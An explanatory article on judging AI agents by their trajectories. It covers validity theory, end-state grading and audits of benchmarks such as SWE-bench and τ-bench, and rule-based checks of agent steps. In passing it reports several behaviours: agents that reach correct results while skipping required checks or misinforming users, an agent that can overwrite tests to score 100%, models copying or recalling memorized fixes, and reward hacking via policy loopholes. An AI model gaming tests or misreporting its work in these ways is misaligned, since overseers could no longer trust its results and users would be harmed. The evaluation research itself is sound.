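# What counts as a good agent trajectory: valid evidence for judging AI agents in finance, medicine, law and safety-critical work

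## What a trajectory is and what makes evidence about it valid

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until something stops it. Companies already sell agents that edit software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. A reader can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent also changes things on the way to its answer, such as by moving money, deleting files or writing to a patient's record. Judging an agent therefore means judging its whole course of action, which researchers call a trajectory. Most published tests reveal little about trajectories. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) typically report only whether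 each attempt passed or failed.

### The loop and the record it leaves

The model starts with the task instructions and whatever the scaffold supplies. The scaffold is the tools, prompts and control code around the model. It determines, for instance, whether the agent can search a database and how many steps it may take. At each step the model produces some text, often including reasoning, and usually a tool call, such as a web search, a command or a file edit. The tool's output or error message becomes part of what the model reads next. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, which can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands. Because the scaffold affects this whole process, a test result applies to the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) notes in its definitions.

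A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop; some papers say "trial" or "episode". The trajectory is the ordered sequence of actions, observations and messages in that run. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, write it as alternating actions and observations, a notation they take from an earlier test framework called ToolEmu. Grouped into pairs, it looks like this:

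τ = ((a1, o1), (a2, o2), …, (aT, oT))

Here a1 is the first action, o1 is what the agent saw in return, and T is the number of steps. Messages fit the same scheme, because a question to the user is an action and the user's reply is an observation.

An observation includes only what the agent saw. The clinic's database holds many facts that the agent never looks up, and some of them may be very important. The end state is the condition of the database, files or other environment when the run stops, so it is separate from anything the agent saw or wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the end state is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

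The log is the stored record of the run. It should contain the trajectory, the agent's starting instructions and the grading it received. Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same complete record, which is fine in casual use, but the difference between a trajectory and its log matters when the record is incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, so reconstructing exactly what the agent read can be difficult.

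The word "policy" has two meanings. For a clinic or an airline, a policy is the set of written rules the agent must follow, such as who may receive a refund. Reinforcement-learning papers use the word for the function that maps an agent's history to its next action, as do Bonagiri and colleagues. An agent always has a policy in this second sense, even when it breaks the written rules.

### One task, three runs

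In an invented case, a patient asks a clinic's agent to renew a prescription for a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The clinic's policy allows renewal only after the agent has read a kidney-function result from the past twelve months. Here are three runs, written as pairs of action and observation.

- **Run A:** (open the patient's record, current prescription shown), (look up kidney function, normal result from seven weeks ago), (renew, renewal confirmed).
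- **Run B:** (open the patient's record, current prescription shown), (renew, renewal confirmed).
- **Run C:** (open the patient's record, current prescription shown), (look up kidney function, no result from the past twelve months), (send the case to a clinician with a note, receipt confirmed).

Runs A and B concern the same patient and leave the same prescription record. A program that compares only that record with the expected one cannot distinguish between them. Run C concerns a patient with no recent result and leaves no new prescription.

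Run A clearly met the objective. In Run B the patient also got the drug, which is probably safe because the unread result happened to be normal. Whether Run C succeeded depends on how the objective is stated. If the objective is "a renewed prescription", Run C failed. If it is "a renewed prescription where the policy permits one", no agent could have done better, and an agent that renewed anyway would have done worse.

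Run B's steps were not acceptable, because it skipped the one check the clinic requires. Some researchers call this a "corrupt success", meaning that the agent reached the right end state by breaking a rule or misinforming the user. Run C followed the policy throughout, but an agent that sent every case to a clinician would also follow it and would save nobody any work.

Researchers can measure how much usefulness an agent gives up by stopping. Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 models the explicit option to quit in 144 simulated tasks whose instructions left out something important. With firm instructions about when to quit, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks. Its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 on a scale of 0 to 3, while its helpfulness score hardly moved (1.05 to 1.03). However, another language model assigned both scores, and the researchers had chosen a setting designed to make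 agents fail. Helpfulness also began at about a third of the maximum, so it had little room to fall. In a clinic where most patients do have a recent result, quitting that often would be a nuisance. GPT-5 began with higher safety and helpfulness scores. It quit only 12% of the tasks under the same instructions, and its safety score still rose from 1.78 to 2.11.

A single run cannot show whether the agent would succeed again. One test is to repeat the same task and measure how often the agent succeeds on all k attempts, a figure known as pass^k. Another is to change the facts, for example by giving the agent a patient whose kidneys are failing. An agent that behaves as in Run B will still renew the drug. The same change also helps in judging Run A, where the agent opened the result but may not have used it. If the agent renews the drug whatever the result is, the lookup did not affect its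 decision.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies this test to AI agents that analyse scientific data. It withdraws the evidence supplied to the agent, or flips it to support a different answer, and checks whether the agent's answer changes. Ordinary scoring gives an answer recalled from training the same credit as one worked out from the data. If the evidence is flipped but the answer key is not updated, an agent that follows the evidence scores zero.

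In practice, these questions have to be answered separately, because the first requires observing the end state, the second the trajectory, and the third further runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes a slightly different division, distinguishing whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. The paper criticizes researchers for treating final-state scores, verdicts by language models, and checks of the trajectory as interchangeable measures of a single notion of success.

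### Validity belongs to a claim

Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent reports that the agent left the correct prescription record in 96 of 100 test cases. We can't judge whether that score is valid until somebody says what it is supposed to prove.

This way of thinking comes from educational and psychological testing. In the early 1950s psychologists were using tests to measure traits such as anxiety, for which there was no agreed measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a trait a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have and to show in their test performance. They asked how to justify inferring a construct from a score, and concluded, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended the idea to the actions people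 take based on a score, and applied it to work samples and realistic simulations as well as written tests. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned it into a procedure in which evaluators write out the argument from test responses to conclusion, including every assumption, and then check whether the assumptions are plausible.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry Kane's method over to machine learning and put it in one line:

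M ∧ A → I

A measurement and a set of assumptions together imply an inference. Researchers first state the inference, then list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and finally narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Stronger claims based on the invented score of 96 need more assumptions. The claim that the agent left the right record in 96 of these 100 cases is only a count and needs almost none. The claim that it would do about as well on new cases of the same kind needs three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for benchmarks in general: the model has had no access to the test cases in training, the cases are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A hundred cases would still leave a range of roughly 90% to 98% for the agent's success rate. The claim that the agent checks kidney function before renewing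 also assumes that no run can reach the right record without the check, but Run B did. So the developer must either look at the trajectories or narrow the claim to "leaves the correct record".

Some testing theorists reject this account. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the instrument, and that an instrument is valid when the attribute it is meant to measure causes the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, because one is about what validity is and the other is about how to establish it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects instead that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether to use it for some purpose. His distinction matters for agents, because a score can be an excellent measure of record-keeping and still be a poor reason to let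 the agent renew prescriptions unsupervised. But "this score measures record-keeping" and "this agent may work unsupervised" are two claims, and an evaluator can require separate evidence for each.

AI research has taken up only part of this tradition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. Slightly less than half came with no argument or data to show that they measured what they were meant to measure.

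### Where the inference breaks

The most useful terms for discussing the validity of agent evaluations come from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Inferring an agent's ability from its score requires both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test claims to measure. Outcome validity holds when the scoring marks a run as a success if and only if the run succeeded.

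Task validity would fail at the clinic if every test patient had a normal, recent kidney result. An agent that renewed everything would then pass even if it couldn't apply the policy. Task validity would also fail if the lookup tool were broken, since no agent could then follow the rules and renew. In τ-bench, a real test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because some of them ask for changes that the rules forbid.

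Outcome validity would fail if the scoring program required a new prescription in every case, because it would then mark Run C as a failure. Whether passing Run B is also an outcome error depends on whether "success" includes following the policy, which somebody has to decide before scoring starts. That decision can be awkward when breaking from the expected solution helps the customer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and considers the result better for the customer than the expected solution, but an airline might disagree.

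Messick describes the same failures as two threats to validity. First, an assessment can leave out part of the construct it claims to measure. For example, a check of the prescription record doesn't show whether the agent read the kidney result. Second, an assessment can be affected by something irrelevant to the construct. An undocumented date format in the lookup tool would make the task harder for reasons unrelated to safe prescribing, and a test case from the model's training data would make it easier.

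Kirgis and colleagues use the terms internal and external validity, which Campbell and Stanley developed for experiments in 1963. For agents, internal validity means that a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. It includes both task validity and outcome validity. External validity means that the ability carries over to the setting where people will use the agent. The clinic's agent might handle tidy test records perfectly but fail on a real one that has the kidney result in a scanned letter from another hospital.

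Whether a flaw threatens internal or external validity can depend on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a cap on how much text an agent may process. If a test is supposed to show what an agent can do in cybersecurity generally, a cap that cuts runs short damages internal validity. If the claim is only about that model with that scaffold under that cap, the score is accurate but may lack external validity, because it may not predict how agents perform without the cap. They treat safety separately from both kinds of validity, since an agent can have an ability, carry it over to real work, and still take a step along the way that no clinic would accept.

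Flaws at different stages of an evaluation can compound. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) imagines an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity in task design, 20% in user simulation and 25% in grading, which leaves 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is hard to say what 30% of validity would be. But the example shows why three flaws that each look tolerable may together leave a score worth very little.

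### The same verdict twice

Reliability is a narrower property. A measure is reliable if grading the same run again under the same conditions gives the same result. The program that compares prescription records is about as reliable as a measure can be. It will pass Run B every time, on every machine, but that result is wrong as evidence that the agent prescribes safely.

Graders also need to be reliable. If a grader passes Run B on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, neither verdict is a sound basis for a claim about that run. Many evaluators do not report reliability. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for agreement by chance. The sample was hand-picked to cover known problems, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

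People also call an agent reliable when it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts. That kind of reliability concerns whether the agent would succeed again, and it is easy to confuse with the grader's reliability, which is a property of the evidence. If a second attempt gets a different result, the agent may have acted differently, or the grader may have judged the same behaviour differently. Grading one stored log twice separates the two, because the agent's behaviour is fixed and any difference in the grades comes from the grader.

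Agreement between graders is reassuring only if they saw the right material. Caban describes a panel that agrees perfectly about conversations with a simulated user who behaves unlike any real user. Anthropic recommends writing tasks on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. That is a good test of whether a task is clear, but two physicians who saw only the final prescription record would still agree that Run A and Run B both passed.

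## Checking the final result

The usual way to score an agent is to run a program on its final result, such as edited code, a changed database or a written answer. The program does not examine how the agent produced that result. This takes little effort and often gives the right verdict, but audits in 2025 and 2026 found wrong verdicts in some of the best-known benchmarks. In several cases, the errors were large enough to change what a score means.

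### Tests on code and comparison of databases

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has never seen (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the patch didn't break something else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them by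 having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague instructions.

τ-bench tests customer service, and its grader compares databases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an online shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing the records, and a policy document that it must follow. The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. Other rules exist only in the document. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, for example, but the agent itself fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for.

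A second language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) plays the customer, working from a script that the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. The script adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the program then computes

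r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, and the run fails if either is 0. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to a stored correct version. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. In the Davis case, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages to her must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

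This only works if each task has exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues wrote the scripts so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome, and revised them after reading trial runs. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The simulated customer is a weak point in both versions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench as its testbed, argues that such customers are unreliable substitutes for people.

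### The case for grading results

Once somebody has written the tests or stored the correct database, a program can grade thousands of runs with almost no extra effort, and it always gives the same end state the same grade. A developer can therefore rerun the whole set after each change to the agent. An agent that claims to have issued a refund gets no credit for it if the refund isn't in the database. Yao and colleagues describe their design as trading slow, noisy human judgement of every run for slow, careful work on the tasks.

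There is also a good argument against grading the steps an agent takes. In its January 2026 guidance on evaluation, Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not expect. It concludes that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." In the earlier clinic example, an agent might look up the patient's kidney function before opening the prescription record. That would be good practice, but a test that required the opposite order would fail the agent.

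Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a flight-booking task that the model failed, and the case shows the limits of fixed tests. A distressed customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the expected response was a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets any customer change cabin, and lets customers in the higher cabins change flights. It upgraded the ticket, then moved the flights. The customer would pay more but get the new dates.

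This is a problem with how τ²-bench defines a correct result, not with grading the agent's path. When the expected answer is a refusal, the database must end up unchanged, so any rebooking fails no matter how the agent arrived at it. End-state grading lets the agent choose its route, but the test's author still has to foresee every acceptable result. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark authors, who should account for every end state that a successful agent could produce.

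This ending is less clearly acceptable than Anthropic's praise for it suggests. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, where a model games a rule or objective in an unintended way. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), which shows that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every path to a modification. So the model seems to have been following the policy as written, and the policy had a gap. The example airline run in the original τ-bench paper even shows the agent refusing to change a basic economy flight and then offering to cancel and rebook. Only the airline can say whether it wants its agents to help customers in this way, and comparing databases won't reveal the answer.

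Anthropic also checks more than the final result. Its sample evaluation for a refund agent requires that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. Anthropic objects to prescribing every step, but an evaluation can still require one or two.

### How often the verdict is wrong

An end-state grader can reject a run that did the job (a false failure) or accept one that didn't (a false pass). The task itself may also be impossible to complete as written. Each problem needs a different fix. False passes raise a score, while false failures and impossible tasks usually lower it.

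In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The researchers then ran experiments to estimate the size of some errors and used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
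|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes every task that calls for a refusal | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | A cheating agent can score 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A delay command in the log counts as an attack even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
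| WebArena (web tasks) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites have changed since the authors wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what a trivial or dishonest agent could score, but they don't measure how far off any real agent's published score is. For instance, SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite them without the password and substitute a test that checks whether 1 equals 1. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from real submissions and a real agent, so they are better evidence of errors that had already happened. The τ-bench figure is still a useful comparison, because an agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, slightly less than an agent that does nothing.

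Small errors can matter too when the leading agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches. As a result, 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were wrong.

The best evidence on false failures comes from agents that operate a browser or desktop by clicking and typing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

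The final count was 122 genuine failures, 16 false failures (10.7%), 7 broken tasks (4.7%) and 5 runs that the evidence could not settle. The false failures and broken tasks together make 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one false failure, the agent had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top posts. In one broken task, the agent had to find the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

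WorkArena's grader, which checks specific records and fields in business software, gave no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. This is mildly encouraging for graders that compare databases, but that result would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 10%. The overall share of wrong verdicts is also fairly uncertain. On the 104 runs that all four judges reviewed, their separate estimates of it ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

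Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit gives no rate of false passes. *Veritas* (2026) looks for false passes by testing the graders. For DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks for each task, it removed one block of changes from the reference solution and ran the checks on what remained. The incomplete patch received full marks in 36 of 106 tasks. *Veritas* also confirmed, by running the graders, that 27 of 82 in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, had at least one defect. One accepted a medical data analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. Another, for a task about gene activity, did not penalize an agent for naming the wrong genes.

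But the audit's solutions were designed to probe the graders, so they show that false passes are possible without showing how often real agents get them. Some defects may never affect a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a τ²-bench telecom tool that does not enforce one of its stated preconditions. Replaying a sample of the benchmark's reference solutions changed no verdict, because none uses the tool on an inactive phone line. An agent might still do so, but the audit had no agent runs to replay.

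### Two audits by OpenAI

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, but OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, so the audit does not show what share of the whole benchmark is flawed.

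In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote the code. The tests for one task import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never names, so a correct patch that uses any other name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task didn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three bugs.

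An agent can still pass such a test if the original fix was in the underlying model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not requested in the issue, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. The flawed tests therefore lower the score of a model that works from the issue alone more than that of a model that has memorized the answer.

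OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. A few months later, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The engineers named tests that checked too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

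The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests let through, and others may be lucky guesses or memorized answers.

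An agent may also pass the tests by copying a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A copied patch can be entirely correct, but a score earned this way is weak evidence that the agent can repair software.

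The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. An independent auditor quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

A patch that passes good tests may still be unfit to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers, who decide in practice which patches their projects accept, either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

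They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ over what is good enough, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. Differences of taste do not seem to explain the result, because scores were still only about half the test scores when METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80%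 of the way to acceptable.

The study covered Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, along with GPT-5, so it does not describe the agents of late 2026. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR says it has not found a limit on what agents can do, and suspects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The one-attempt result is still the relevant one for an employer who plans to merge whatever passes the tests.

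METR's study and OpenAI's audit may be compatible, although they seem to disagree about how often tests are unfair. METR's maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, while OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it examined. But OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and a patch can be bad even if the problem's tests are unfair. METR would also miss a false failure if a maintainer rejected a working patch for its style. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true share of issues where tests reject a valid patch could be nearly a fifth.

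### What a correct end state proves

A sound end-state check shows that a specified change occurred, such as an order's status changing to "return requested" or a previously failing test now passing. This is much stronger evidence than an agent's own report that it has finished.

A check can catch side effects only in the parts of the environment it covers. τ-bench compares the entire database, so an agent that returns the water bottle but also cancels an unrelated order will fail. A program that inspected only the water bottle's order would pass this agent, which is why Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the environment that the task should leave unchanged. Even a complete comparison misses actions that don't change the database, such as opening another customer's record and reading her address. SWE-bench detects damage to other parts of the software only if somebody has written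 a test for it.

Skipped checks are even harder to detect from the final result. τ-bench's tools block a payment method that isn't on file, and if the agent charges for the wrong number of bags, the final database shows the mistake. But the shop's policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a return, and an agent that doesn't wait for it leaves the same database as one that does. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Run B at the clinic is the same kind of corrupt success.

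Checking the final result can also miss false statements to the user. τ-bench searches the agent's messages only for the required strings. An agent could tell Mei Davis that she will save $54.04 one way and $41.64 the other, then invent a deadline for returning the bottle, and still pass if the database is correct.

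## Checking the steps against written rules

In Run B, the agent renewed the drug without looking at the kidney result. To catch a corrupt success like this, an evaluator has to compare the run's steps with a standard. The standard can be a complete reference sequence of steps, a set of precise rules, or a policy document that a person or a language model interprets.

### Matching a reference path

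The simplest method is to list the tool calls a good agent would make and compare each run with the list. Google Cloud, which sells tools for testing agents, offers three versions of this comparison. An exact match requires the same actions in the same order, with no extra actions. An in-order match allows extra actions, as long as the listed ones appear in the right order. An any-order match also allows extra actions, but the listed ones can appear in any order.

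Suppose the clinic's reference path is to open the record, look up kidney function and renew. The three versions grade five runs as follows.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, look up, renew (Run A) | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| Look up, open, renew | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| Open, look up, check allergies, renew | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| Open, renew, look up | fail | fail | pass | no |
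| Open, renew (Run B) | fail | fail | fail | no |

All three versions correctly reject Run B, but none judges every case in the table correctly. The two stricter versions reject the agent that looked up the kidney result first. The loosest version accepts an agent that renewed the drug and only then checked whether it was safe. An agent that found the result on a summary page, without using the lookup tool, would fail all three.

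Whoever writes the test could list several reference paths, but would then have to foresee every acceptable one. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends its strict matching mode for cases such as requiring a policy lookup before an authorization. Strict matching fixes the order of every step, although this example only requires the lookup to come before the authorization.

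### Rules about order

A better approach is to write down only the constraint that matters. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to describe how programs should behave over time, can express the clinic's rule in one line:

¬renew W read

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula is true if the agent does not renew before it reads the kidney result. It is also true if the agent never reads the result and never renews.

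In Run A, the agent opens the record and reads the result before any renewal, so the rule holds. In Run B, the agent renews at the second step without having read anything, so the rule fails. In Run C, the agent looks for a result, finds none from the past twelve months and never renews, so the rule holds. The formula is also correct for every other run in the table.

"Read" still needs a definition. If calling the lookup tool is enough, an agent could get no recent result, renew anyway and pass. So "read" should mean that the tool returned a result from the past twelve months.

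*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for such rules and software that checks runs against them. Rules can refer to the tools an agent called, what it passed to them, what they returned and how often it called them. The built-in "Before" test compares the first use of two tools and fails if either is missing. "Read before renew" would therefore fail Run C because it never renews, even though it followed the policy. The weak until operator avoids this problem, but it needs custom definitions of "renew" and "read" that refer to the current step, because the built-in tests apply to the whole run.

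Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families on 12 procedures at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`, so a model could not guess the procedure from the names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but had an average compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but gave the correct answer in 43% of runs.

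These results show that an agent can get the right answer without following the procedure, or follow the procedure and still get the wrong answer. They don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did anything dangerous. The software derived the rules for each task from one correct run, and the most heavily weighted rule required that run's whole sequence of calls in order. That rule is in-order matching again, with the same weakness. Elkoussy and Perez think many of the violations came from models skipping lookups or batching calls that the procedure makes one at a time. Since these tools keep no memory between calls, batching may often have been harmless.

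Software can also use precise rules to stop a bad action before it happens. It adds the agent's proposed call to the run so far and checks whether that would break a rule in a way no later step could fix. For example, it can block an agent that tries to renew without having read the result. If the rule is that the agent must eventually notify the patient, the software can't find a violation until the run ends, because the agent might still do so.

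In one setting, the software blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Compliance rose for five of the seven models (from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and fell slightly for the other two. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower under it than with no blocking. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can do harm. At the clinic, for example, the agent might have cancelled the old prescription but not yet issued the new one.

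### Checking what the agent says

The rules so far cover tool calls, but an agent can make every call correctly and still mislead the user. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation that covers both. It divides an agent's actions into reading information, writing (changing records) and communicating with the user. It then compares these actions with the policy and with what the tools returned, in four integrity checks:

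- **Policy compliance:** did the agent's actions follow the policy? Run B fails this check.
- **Policy faithfulness:** did the agent describe the policy correctly? It fails if it tells a patient that anyone can renew without a kidney test.
- **Execution consistency:** did the agent do what it said it did? It fails if it says it has sent the case to a clinician but hasn't.
- **Data faithfulness:** do the facts it gave the user match what the tools returned? It fails if it tells the patient that a result is normal without having seen one.

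Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered the user's direct questions. Every check gives 1 or 0, and the method multiplies them all by the benchmark's own verdict:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success. The next four factors are the integrity checks in the order above, and the last two cover the user's wishes and questions. A single 0 makes the product 0, so each check is a gate, meaning that failing it fails the whole run. A run with U = 1 and U′ = 0 is a corrupt success. Cao and colleagues also checked for correct account references, protection of personal data and polite language, but left these out of the formula because every model scored perfectly on them.

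They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, the customer-service test that compares final databases. GPT-5 also judged the six checks, so it graded its own runs as well as those of the other two models. The table gives each result before and after the gates, including pass^4 (success on all four runs).

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
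|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success rate | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.68 → 0.16 |
| Retail, pass^4 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.03 |
| Airline, success rate | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Airline, pass^4 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.02 |

Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks) of the successes were corrupt. The gates also reversed the ranking of two models on the retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by the benchmark's own count but fell well behind it once the gates applied, because more of its successes broke the rules.

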